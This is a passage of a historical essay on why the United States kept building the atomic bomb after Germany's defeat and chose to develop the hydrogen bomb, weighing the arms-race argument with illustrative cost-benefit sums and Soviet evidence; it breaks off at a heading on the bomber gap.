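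### Two billion dollars

Before he met Szilard, Byrnes had written to Roosevelt about the project's spending. His letter of 3 March 1945, sent as director of war mobilisation, said that the total was approaching two billion dollars, with no definite assurance that the project would produce a weapon. He warned that a failure would bring a relentless investigation. Congress had voted most of the money without knowing what it was for. Truman had started to ask questions in 1943, when he chaired a Senate committee on war spending, but stopped at Stimson's request.

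Later that March the under-secretary of war, Robert Patterson, asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. In his record of the conversation, which Byers quotes, Groves said he had heard no such rumours. He predicted that backing out would make "a complete mess" of everything and damage the reputation of anyone who had backed the project or merely let it proceed. The two men also agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead.

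In his memoir, Groves says the first serious talk of not using the bomb came in the weeks after Germany's surrender, and he again attributes the question to Patterson. Unless Patterson asked twice, the record made at the time shows that Groves's date is at least six weeks too late.

Szilard recalled that Byrnes brought up Congress with him too, asking how anyone could get it to fund atomic research after the war without showing results for the money already spent. The first test, in July, settled that worry. Anders (1988) writes in *Who Approved the Trinity Test* that the test proved the effort was not "an expensive failure". It also gave American leaders a possible diplomatic weapon and hope of ending the war without an invasion or Soviet troops.

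### The sum for December 1944

The earlier sum for the end of 1944 gave Germany one chance in a thousand of a monopoly and put the remaining cost at 2. A supporter of the project could say that this was too favourable to the objectors. So suppose the chance of a German monopoly was 0.01 if the Allies stopped and zero if they went on, and that finishing would cost 4. The harm of a German monopoly is still 100. These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones. The benefit of finishing, as far as Germany is concerned, is

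(0.01 − 0) × 100 = 1,

which is less than 4. Germany's chance would have to be above 0.04 before the German reason was enough by itself.

Any other benefit goes on the same side. Call it *B*. The Allies should finish the bomb if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* + *B* > the remaining cost.

With these numbers, continuing the work is the right decision only if *B* is more than 3. *B* might come from a shorter war with Japan, influence over the Soviet Union, or both.

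The remaining cost matters because it is the only cost a government can still avoid. In the sum for 1942, the whole project cost 10. By December 1944 the Allies had built the factories and spent 6, leaving 4 to spend. Suppose a shorter war with Japan was worth 5. That would not have justified spending 10 in 1942, but it would justify spending another 4 to finish the project.

If the shorter war is worth only 2, the total benefit is 3 and the Allies should stop, because finishing would cost another 4. They will have spent 6 with nothing to show for it, but they can't recover the 6 by finishing. Finishing to avoid wasting it would increase their loss from 6 to 7.

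Groves described the opposite process in his memoir, writing that the government became increasingly committed to using the bomb as "we poured more and more money and effort into the project". This was a good reason to go on if he meant that the factories made a bomb cheaper to finish, but a bad one if he meant that the government could not admit to having wasted the money. His remark about reputations suggests that reluctance to admit waste had some influence. Byrnes's question to Szilard mixes good and bad reasons, since showing results might have helped to win money for later research, but officials could also have asked Congress for it on the merits.

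A race argument can lead a country to build a weapon even if the rival drops out halfway. The United States paid for the factories because it feared Germany, and after that a much smaller benefit was enough to justify the remaining work. A crash programme can therefore become harder to stop as it nears completion, even if everyone involved reasons well.

But going on had drawbacks beyond the money still to be spent. If finishing and using the bomb would make a later arms race worse, as Franck and his colleagues argued, that harm was still entirely avoidable in December 1944. Suppose the 4 covers only money and labour, and the harm from the arms race adds 3. The total against going on is then 7. Even if a shorter war is worth 5, the benefits come to 6, so stopping is better. The officials who wanted to go on rarely included this harm, and some, including Byrnes, counted the American lead as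 a gain.

### Which explanations fit the dates

Several of these statements come from people speaking years later, when they knew how the war had ended and that the Soviet Union had become the main enemy.

| Date | What someone said or did | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 1943 | A committee prefers the Japanese fleet as the first target. | Minutes of the meeting |
| March 1944 | Groves says the purpose is to subdue the Soviets. | Rotblat's memory, published in 1985 |
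| September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill name Japan and plan to continue the work after its defeat. | Signed note |
| 30 December 1944 | Roosevelt is willing to bomb Germany. | Groves's later memory |
| 3 March 1945 | Byrnes warns of an investigation if the project fails. | His memorandum |
| 27 March 1945 | Groves and Patterson agree to go ahead whether or not there is a race. | Groves's note of the talk |
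| 23 April 1945 | Groves cites a shorter war and a continuing American lead. | His memorandum |
| 28 May 1945 | Byrnes expects the bomb to make the Russians manageable. | Szilard's later memory |

The war with Japan is the best explanation for why the work continued. Officials were already thinking about Japan before the German threat ended, and the war gave them a reason to hurry, since a bomb finished after Japan surrendered would save no lives. Some people were also thinking about the Soviet Union in the same period, but most of the written evidence dates from 1945. The Soviet Union was also a weaker reason to hurry, because if it was years behind, a six-month delay would have reduced the American lead only slightly.

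At the 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer recalled that the laboratory had never tried harder to speed up its work than between Germany's surrender and the use of the bomb. He said he had understood that it was important to have the weapon ready for the war in Japan, and had been told that the government wanted to know how far the work had progressed before the Potsdam conference in July. The conference was partly about the Soviet role in the war against Japan, so by then the two motives were hard to separate.

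Groves told the same hearing that there had been no acceleration. He said he had been under orders from the beginning to save even a single day wherever he could. Anyone on the project who thought something would delay completion by a day was to telephone him. The two men were probably describing the same thing from different positions. The orders did not change, but most of the uranium-235 and plutonium reached Los Alamos in 1945, where people had to turn it into weapons.

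### Momentum in the laboratories

People under orders to save every day have little time to ask whether the work should continue. Byers reports that Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, was asked about this in an interview near the end of his life. He answered rather ruefully that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

A comparison between Los Alamos and Chicago supports this explanation. The Chicago laboratory had solved most of its problems by 1944, while Los Alamos was still under deadline pressure. The Franck Report and Szilard's petition both came from Chicago, and few people at Los Alamos asked whether to go on. Groves told Freed that the Chicago scientists "were not as busy as the others" and so had time for academic discussions. He meant this as a criticism, but it also suggests how momentum can keep busy people from questioning their work.

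Chicago and Los Alamos also differed in other ways. Szilard was in Chicago and would have argued wherever he worked. Los Alamos was isolated on a New Mexico plateau, and Oppenheimer discouraged petitions there. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how many people would have objected if they had had more time.

Groves gave a less flattering explanation of the Chicago objections. In a 1965 interview held by the Nuclear Museum, he said Szilard had been "perfectly satisfied" to use the bomb on Hitler and lost his enthusiasm only when that was no longer possible. He told Freed that the objectors had spoken up only after Germany's surrender and did not seem to feel the same way about Japan. Many of them had joined because of Germany, as they said themselves. But someone who accepts a terrible weapon only as protection against a German one is consistent in opposing its use against a country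 that has no such weapon. Groves also had the date wrong. The U.S. Army's history of the project places the first doubts in Chicago by early 1945, and Szilard wrote his memorandum for Roosevelt in March, both before Germany surrendered.

### What the scientists knew and what they wanted

Secrecy partly explains why the work continued in the winter of 1944. Norris writes that Groves tried to limit news of the German failure to keep the scientists working, though Norris thinks Goudsmit probably told some of them. But secrecy cannot explain why the work sped up after 8 May 1945, when everyone knew that Germany had surrendered.

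The larger effect of secrecy was to keep doubters apart. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and Wilson believed for years that nobody had left. At Chicago the army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. They got round the order by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where those supposedly waiting their turn could talk. One of these scientists, the physicist John Simpson, later said he had not known that Franck and Szilard were already working on the same questions.

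Rotblat asked his colleagues, before he left the project and long afterwards, why they had stayed. They most often cited scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should begin only after the test. Others were willing to put the debate off until peace came because they believed the bomb would save many American lives. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought these groups were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

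His list is valuable because he knew the people, but he was not a neutral observer, since he had left the project while they stayed. Some of the conversations also took place decades later. Curiosity is a weak explanation of the project as a whole. It may explain why a physicist stayed until July 1945, but not why the government kept paying for the factories. Most people also kept working after the test had satisfied their curiosity, through the three weeks until Hiroshima.

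Several of these motives worked together in Wilson's case. He had a Quaker pacifist background and had joined because he thought the Allies needed to deter Germany. At Los Alamos he organised a meeting about the bomb, on "the impact of the gadget on civilization". Oppenheimer came and argued that the project should continue even after Germany's defeat, because the world had to learn how dangerous the bomb was before it could find ways to control it. Wilson accepted this, though he thought a demonstration in an empty place would be enough, and the news of Hiroshima left him deeply depressed.

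Oppenheimer's argument does not depend on a rival. It makes sense if people cannot agree to control a weapon they have never seen, and the later failure of international control does not prove him wrong. But his argument supports finishing one bomb and showing it to the world. Wilson's point was that it does not support using two on cities without warning.

"Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day," Wilson recalled. He said that, given everything he believed in, he would have liked to stop, and he could not understand why he had not, except that "it was not in the air". A quarter of a century after the test, he wrote that the thought had never occurred to him and that, as far as he knew, none of his friends had raised it. He regretted not leaving. This is hard to reconcile with the meeting he organised, where Oppenheimer evidently thought the question of whether the project should go on needed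 an answer. Perhaps Wilson had considered that question but had never thought of leaving the project himself.

Groves remembered only two people on the project who objected on religious grounds. One was a Quaker engineer who, Groves told Freed, kept working after officials explained the purpose to him, "not in a threatening way". It seems that talking to people who had doubts was usually enough to keep them working.

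### The historians' disagreement

Historians have mostly asked why the United States used the bomb, but their answers also bear on why it finished building one. The National Security Archive, which publishes a large collection of related documents, lists several open questions, including whether Japan would have surrendered earlier if the Americans had promised to let it keep its emperor.

Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), and at greater length thirty years later, that Truman and Byrnes did not need the bomb to defeat Japan and used it largely to impress the Soviet Union. The British physicist Patrick Blackett had made a similar case in the 1940s, and Byers tends to agree with him. Byrnes's talk with Szilard is among the best evidence for this view. But Truman became president in April 1945, and Byrnes's influence over atomic policy dates from that spring, so their motives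 may explain some of what happened in July and August but cannot explain why the work continued through the previous winter.

Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), traced the diplomatic motive back to Roosevelt, who had sided with Churchill against Bohr and chosen to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Sherwin also emphasised that Roosevelt's advisers had long assumed they would use the weapon in the war. Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, gave that assumption more weight. He argued that Truman inherited it and saw no reason to question it, and that ending the war would have been enough reason for officials to use the bomb. He saw the hope of influencing the Soviet Union as a bonus that made them less inclined to look for alternatives.

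The committee's discussion in May 1943 supports Bernstein's version. It took place before anybody had told Truman about the bomb, and the members gave the risk of helping Germany as the reason for their choice of target. Officials can acquire a second motive later, so the discussion does not refute Alperovitz, but it makes it harder to believe that they would have stopped if the Soviet Union had not been a concern.

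Wellerstein questions how much Truman decided. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) he argues that Truman did not fully understand that the first target was a city full of civilians. Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto, the old capital, partly because it was large enough to show the full extent of the damage, but Stimson insisted on sparing it. Truman agreed with Stimson, and Wellerstein thinks Truman came away believing he had chosen a military target over a civilian one. This reading depends on a diary entry and on what Truman said in the following days, which other historians take as self-deception or an excuse.

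Groves's memoir gives Wellerstein some support. Groves wrote that Truman's decision was "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans". A few paragraphs later he praised the same decision as an act of unsurpassed courage, in which the president personally determined the course of a major operation. The first description fits the documents better. By the time Truman learned what the project was for, the factories were running, a committee was about to choose the cities, and his advisers disagreed mainly about how to use the bomb.

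On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman forbade any further atomic bombing without his express permission, but the factories went on making material for more bombs.

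## The hydrogen bomb and the question of Soviet restraint

People who use the race argument often add that the rival will build the weapon whatever we do, so holding back would achieve nothing. The German case could not test this claim, because Germany never made a serious attempt at a bomb. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. The dispute is about how much of its effort was a response to American work, and whether the United States could safely have waited.

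### The Soviet atomic project

Early in 1942, Georgii Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. He sent calculations and a sketch of a bomb to Igor Kurchatov, a senior colleague who had left nuclear research when the war came. According to the Nuclear Museum, Kurchatov did not reply, so Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

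In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb says it is unclear whether the letter, sent in April, would have made a difference by itself. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the British MAUD report, almost certainly from John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union. So the Soviets learned partly from the Allied project that a bomb was feasible.

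That September the State Defense Committee, Stalin's wartime cabinet, issued *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), an order for the Academy of Sciences to resume its research. The academy had until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Kurchatov took charge, but the project stayed small. In a wartime letter to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, Kurchatov described the "colossal development of this work abroad" and pleaded for more support.

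Beria had good reason to believe him. Klaus Fuchs and other spies were sending a "running commentary" on the Manhattan Project, according to The Independent. But a former KGB officer later said that Beria had suspected disinformation, much as Groves's advisers suspected a trick in the German physics journals. The Soviet Union did not start a crash programme despite years of excellent intelligence about a rival's bomb. Stalin may have seen no urgency, or a country fighting for survival may just have had few resources to spare.

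### Stalin's order of August 1945

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the State Defense Committee's *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* (1945). It put Beria in charge of the atomic bomb and ordered him to gather more foreign intelligence about uranium and atomic weapons. The Special Committee had "practically unlimited authority" and answered directly to Stalin, according to a history published by the Wilson Center. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's research, quotes Stalin as telling Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like."

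Holloway argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny him gains in the Far East and dictate the postwar settlement. Holloway is inferring Stalin's motive, because the order records only what Stalin did and when. The end of the war would have freed money and people anyway, but Germany had surrendered in May, and Stalin waited until the United States had used the bomb.

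Espionage helped to set the design of the Soviet atomic bomb. In June 1946 the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* ordered two types of bomb, the first modelled on the American plutonium bomb tested in New Mexico. Even with that model and the labour of hundreds of thousands of prisoners in the uranium mines and elsewhere, the work took four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months after the government's target date.

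The American bomb therefore explains much of why the Soviets hurried, but it explains less well why they had a project at all. Stalin had approved the project in 1942 and would probably have expanded it at some point after the war. Without Hiroshima, the Soviet Union would most likely still have built a bomb, but later.

### The committee's report of October 1949

The Soviet test, which Truman announced on 23 September 1949, surprised most of Washington. York, a weapons physicist who became the first director of the Livermore laboratory in 1952, recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most of the proposals that followed were for more uranium, more atomic bombs and better ways to deliver them. But a small group wanted the fastest possible development of the hydrogen bomb, or Super. The group included the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, Senator Brien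 McMahon, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the nuclear programme.

The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They heard from George Kennan, the diplomat and expert on Russia, and from Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

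The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended making more material for atomic bombs and developing smaller ones for the battlefield. It also supported tests of "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. It opposed only the Super. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties, but the committee gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

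All eight opposed an all-out effort and explained why in two annexes. Conant, whose warnings about Germany had helped to start the crash programme of 1942, wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer and four others also signed. They said that the Super's possible power had no limit, that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They thought the United States should never build it, whatever the Soviet Union did, and hoped that American restraint would help to limit war. When a lawyer asked Oppenheimer in 1954 whether the annex opposed only a crash programme, he answered, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, "No. It opposed the program."

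The minority annex, by Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, used harsher language, calling the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but put more weight on an agreement. Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong and, at the same time, invite other countries to pledge not to build it. The commission took this to mean that the United States would forgo the weapon only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same. York sees a looser link because Fermi and Rabi did not say what should follow a refusal. At the 1954 hearing, Fermi recalled wanting to "outlaw the thing before it was born", a phrase Polenberg (2002) used as the heading for his testimony in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

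### Why atomic bombs might be enough

Both annexes answer the fear that the Soviet Union would build the Super anyway by arguing that the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs. The majority wrote that if the Soviet Union used a Super, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs "would be comparably effective". Fermi and Rabi also thought those bombs an adequate means of retaliation, and they expected the United States to detect a test by any country that broke its pledge.

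Simple geometry supports them, because the area destroyed grows only roughly as the yield to the power of two-thirds. A bomb with 100 times the yield of an atomic bomb destroys about

100^(2/3) ≈ 22

times the area, and one with 1,000 times the yield destroys 100 times the area. These results are close to the majority's own figures of 20 to 100. Several dozen atomic bombs could therefore do about as much damage as one Super, and could also be spread over several cities.

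The hydrogen bomb, or Super, also competed with fission bombs for resources. Designers expected it to need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors make with neutrons they could otherwise use to make plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), sent to Truman on 9 November, reported that Supers might not greatly increase the total area the United States could destroy by 1956.

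The argument had gaps because it assumed that enough American bombers would survive a first attack to retaliate, and that Stalin would find atomic retaliation unbearable. In May 1949 a military committee had concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Such attacks could still be a deterrent, since a ruler might avoid a war even if he expected to survive it. But the finding made the existing stockpile of atomic bombs look less decisive than the two annexes suggested.

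The commissioners split three to two against building the Super at that time. David Lilienthal, the chairman, thought Americans already relied too heavily on atomic weapons. Another commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, argued that waiting would be easier to reverse than going ahead. Strauss and Gordon Dean, the minority, wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controlling such weapons, and to build the Super if that failed and the military agreed.

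### The case for going ahead

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defence on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. They thought an American hydrogen bomb might deter war and would give commanders more choices if war came. They also said that other countries could still develop the bomb if the United States held back, but gave no evidence for this.

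Two days later, Strauss (1949) gave a fuller argument in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He put the chance that the Super would work at better than even. He argued that the atomic test proved Soviet competence and that the Russians had certainly known the principle for some years. Development might take only two years, so a Soviet project that had started early "may be well along to completion". He added that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

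This was evidence of what the Soviet Union could do, but Strauss had no evidence that it had made much progress. His argument against a public renunciation was stronger. He doubted that the Kremlin would believe it, and thought that if the United States changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviets might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. If he was right, a decision to wait would be harder to reverse than Smyth thought.

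Strauss also held that the United States had to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". On that principle, the country would need the Super even if atomic bombs could deter a Soviet one. Dean argued on more practical grounds that a Soviet monopoly might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe, and that Soviet leaders might postpone a war if they knew a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow.

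Teller had argued for years that the hydrogen bomb was inevitable. He wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, they could only delay it by some years. Senator McMahon sent Truman a very long letter about the "profundity of the atomic crisis".

### Truman's question

Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into a decision, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he had little doubt about what he would decide. On 31 January 1950 he met his three advisers on the matter, Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence. By a later account, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when the advisers said yes, he answered that in that case the United States had no choice.

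Truman wrote to Lilienthal that day, asking the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, according to the summary in Nonproarchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). In public he said he had told the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, The New York Review of Books recounts.

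Fuchs had confessed to British authorities at the end of January that he had given Moscow early American work on the Super. Physics Today (1996) reports that the news came too late to affect Truman's decision, but that Teller and others then used it to argue for haste.

Truman asked only about the first premise of the race argument, that the rival can build the weapon. The scientists who opposed the Super had already accepted it. The commissioners all agreed that the Russians could probably develop the bomb about as fast as the United States could. The two sides disagreed about how much harm a Soviet lead would do and what an American project would add to the danger.

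The earlier test for building, *p* × *f* × *H* > *R*, shows why Truman could not settle the matter by asking whether the Russians could do it. His advisers could have said yes whether the United States should build or wait. Suppose the Soviet Union was 90 per cent likely to get the Super first if the United States held back, and that building it would remove all of the resulting harm but add a risk of 10. If Soviet leaders with a monopoly could dictate terms to the West, *H* might be 100. The left side would then be 90, and the United States should build. If American atomic bombs would deter them anyway, *H* might be only 5. The left side would then be 4.5, and the United States should wait.

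### What the Soviet Union was already doing

Soviet interest in a hydrogen bomb was more than four years old when Truman made his announcement. *The Times* of London reported in October 1945 that the physicist Mark Oliphant thought a bomb could have a thousand times the energy of existing types. Within days, according to *Physics Today* (1996), Beria had a Soviet scientist ready to question Niels Bohr about a superbomb.

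In June 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm formed a group in Moscow to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Andrei Sakharov, then 27, was a member. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he had turned down two invitations to join the atomic project because he did not want to leave fundamental research. The atomic bomb still had priority, but the group was at work nineteen months before Truman's decision.

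That rules out the claim that Truman started the Soviet hydrogen bomb project, but he may have speeded it up. York dates the high-priority programmes in both countries to about the same time, late 1949 and early 1950, and the formal Soviet order came less than four weeks after Truman's public announcement. The American decision could have hurried that order, or Soviet officials could have prepared it beforehand.

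Earlier American work also influenced the Soviet program. Soviet scientists knew from Fuchs that Los Alamos had studied the Super, and the Soviet leadership could not have known how low a priority it had there. Each government could therefore cite the other's research as a reason for its own.

### The tests, 1952 to 1955

The Teller-Ulam design, which Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam invented in 1951, uses a small fission bomb to set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. York uses the word "superbomb" only for weapons that can do this. In the table below, a kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT.

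| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Superbomb, with liquid fuel that made it impractical as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | About 400 kilotons | Fission bomb with a limited amount of fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb with solid fuel, suitable for aircraft |
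| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First superbomb | 1 to 5 megatons | Superbomb with solid fuel |

The August 1953 figure comes from sakharov.space. The November 1955 range is an early American estimate that Strauss (1955), by then chairman of the commission, gave President Eisenhower. York dates that test a day later.

The Soviet test of August 1953 came only nine months after Mike, but the weapon was much smaller and of another type. Supporters of Truman's decision often cite the short interval as proof that he acted just in time. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, puts the gap between the first American and Soviet weapons of Mike's type at three years. It also credits Sakharov with the ideas behind both Soviet designs.

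A three-year lead does not by itself show that Truman was wrong. He could not have known in January 1950 how far the Soviet Union had got, and his decision helped to create the lead.

### York's case for waiting

York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb. He also assumed that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, as the committee recommended.

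On these assumptions, the Soviet test of August 1953 would still have taken place. The United States would have detected that it was partly thermonuclear and started its own crash programme. The real programme took about 32 months from Truman's secret order to the Mike test, so the same pace would have produced an American superbomb in April 1956. York thought it would probably have been quicker, because by 1953 American designers would have had faster computers, three more years of theoretical work and results from the booster tests.

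In York's "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union still tests its superbomb in November 1955, and the United States is up to five months behind. York argued that this lag would hardly have mattered, because a country needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. The United States would also have had the 500-kiloton fission bomb and a large stock of smaller ones.

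He thought it more likely that the United States would still have been first. Soviet scientists learned from the Mike test that there was a much better way to build a hydrogen bomb. Without it, he guessed, they would not have tested a superbomb until 1957 or 1958, after the United States had.

York's argument is strongest on the worst case, because it relies on known dates and does not require Soviet goodwill. It is weakest on the invention itself, because Teller and Ulam found their design while working on an experiment prompted by the first Soviet atomic test. Nobody can say that Americans would have found it on schedule after a later start.

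York's guess about the Soviet delay is also uncertain. He suggested that Soviet scientists had learned something from Mike's fallout. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that several colleagues reached the decisive "Third Idea" at about the same time. Kirkus Reviews, summarising Holloway's book, calls the Soviet hydrogen bomb largely an indigenous achievement. These accounts make it less likely that Soviet scientists copied the design, but the size of the American explosion could still have encouraged them.

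York was assessing military safety and did not answer Dean's worry about how allies would react if the Soviet Union tested a superbomb first. He also wrote in the 1970s, when the outcome was known. The committee had reached a similar conclusion in 1949 without hindsight, because its argument depended on the American stock of atomic bombs and not on slow Soviet progress.

### Sakharov's objection

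Sakharov's memoirs, published in 1990, contain the best-known objection from the Soviet side. He wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the hydrogen bomb could do and that nothing would have persuaded them to give it up. If the United States had stopped or suspended its work, they would have taken this for a cunning trick, or for stupidity or weakness, and pressed on either way. For the same reason, he dismissed the agreement that Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

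In passages quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Sakharov recalled that nobody had asked him in 1948 whether he wanted to join, but that he worked with total absorption because he felt an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". His position then was "practically a mirror image" of Teller's, with the two countries swapped. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, he justified the work, as American scientists did, by the danger of the other side having a monopoly.

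This is good evidence that the race argument persuaded able people on both sides, but less direct evidence about Stalin. In 1950 Sakharov was a junior physicist with no part in high policy. By the time he wrote his memoirs, he had spent years opposing the Soviet state, which he compared to a cancer cell, and that may have influenced his view of what its leaders would have done. But he had worked under Beria and had no reason to make the American decision look better than it was.

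Holloway writes that Stalin was deliberately stubborn in response to the American atomic monopoly because he feared that compromise would look weak and invite more pressure. According to the book catalogue Amok Dispatch, Holloway doubts that Stalin would have shown restraint in return if the Americans had held back on the hydrogen bomb, or if they had told him about the atomic bomb before Hiroshima, as Bohr had wanted. He attributes this to Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

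Sakharov and York can both be right, because York assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore American restraint and argued that the United States would have been safe anyway. Sakharov's testimony therefore weakens the majority annex's case, which relied partly on the influence of America's example, much more than it weakens York's.

The case for waiting is also weaker if the Soviet Union was going to build the Super regardless. Most of the dangers of a world with hydrogen bombs would then have come whatever Truman did, so his decision added less to them. In the earlier calculation, American restraint was the better choice because the benefit of building, 4.5, was smaller than the added risk, 10. If two competing programmes were coming in any case, the added risk might be only 3, and building would again be the better choice.

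York argued that delay was valuable in itself. Stalin died in March 1953. If the ideas behind the superbomb had come a few years later, Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have been in power, and York thought both took arms limitation more seriously than their predecessors had. He thought the chance was well below one half that they would have agreed to forgo the weapon, but that the benefit was large enough to justify a small risk. Sakharov's account concerns Stalin and Beria, so it cannot settle whether their successors would have agreed.

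The weapons may also have made leaders more cautious. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgii Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization". After the Geneva summit in July 1955, the British prime minister said the deterrent power of hydrogen bombs had convinced every country present that none of the others wanted war. Holloway takes such remarks as evidence that the leaders had come to see nuclear war as unacceptable. But the Soviet Union did not test its first true superbomb until four months after Geneva, so this shared caution did not require both sides to have one. Sakharov thought the balance of terror might have helped prevent a third world war, but was "not at all sure".

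### The proposal to ban the first test

In 1952 a group of American advisers proposed a middle course between building the hydrogen bomb and renouncing it, which was to ask the Soviet Union to agree that neither country would test one. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had appointed them to a panel on disarmament that spring. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy head of the CIA. Its secretary was McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to President Kennedy. Bush urged Acheson to postpone the Mike test until the United States had approached the Soviets.

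A ban on testing hydrogen bombs avoided a problem that had blocked earlier plans for international control. Those plans would have banned making atomic bombs, which required inspectors inside Soviet factories, and Stalin would not allow them. A test ban required much less inspection because the United States expected to detect a large test from a distance. The committee had said in 1949 that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, so a country that obeyed the ban could continue its research but could not be confident of having a usable weapon.

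The proposal also partly met Sakharov's objection. The United States would not have had to trust Stalin or hope that its example would move him. If he refused, it could go ahead with the Mike test after a few months' delay. If he agreed and then cheated, a Soviet test would reveal it, and American designers would have a device almost ready to fire.

A ban would have been hard to define because it needed a line between superbombs and boosted fission bombs, and the United States had already tested a boosted bomb in 1951. Soviet scientists were preparing their own partly thermonuclear device, so Stalin would have had to give up a test he probably expected within a year or so. He might also have accepted the ban to gain time while his designers caught up. Proposing it would have been an easy way to find out what he wanted, but the evidence about his character suggests he would probably have refused.

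The administration rejected the delay in October. Officials feared losing time in the race, and the military wanted the results. Truman preferred not to hold the test just before the presidential election, but he did not order a postponement. Bush testified in 1954 that the test had ended the chance of the only kind of agreement with the Soviet Union he then thought possible. Bundy later called the episode a missed chance.

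Mike exploded on 1 November 1952, three days before the election. Nobody had put the proposal to the Soviet government.

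## Estimates of Soviet strength, from the first bomb to the missile gap

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. American intelligence had expected the test around 1953, or about 1952 according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. But during the 1950s the same agencies twice overestimated Soviet strength, forecasting hundreds of bombers and then hundreds of missiles that the Soviet Union did not build.

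People who distrust the race argument often cite those two later errors as proof that governments reliably overestimate their rivals. If they do, *p*, the chance that the rival gets the weapon first, is always lower than officials think, and a sceptic can discount their estimate without seeing the evidence. The American fear of a German bomb fits this rule, but the Soviet test of 1949 does not, because it came sooner than most American officials expected.

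### Overestimating as insurance

The CIA, the State Department and the armed services' intelligence branches put their main forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates. These were agreed judgements, but any agency could record a dissent. For most of the 1950s the armed services supplied the figures on Soviet forces.

Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* explains why estimates of Soviet strength tended to be high. Analysts had little information, and they leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defense than the country needed. Garthoff objects that they treated Soviet strength as fixed, although it depended partly on what the United States built.

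The shock of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 encouraged this caution. In April 1950 the CIA judged that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The State Department and all the military intelligence offices dissented, and the CIA dropped the judgement within two months. In August it credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, though Garthoff says the Soviets had none ready for use. From 1946 to 1952, estimates of Soviet wartime capabilities usually placed the worst case a year and a half to two years ahead, and that date moved later as the years passed.

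### The bomber gap

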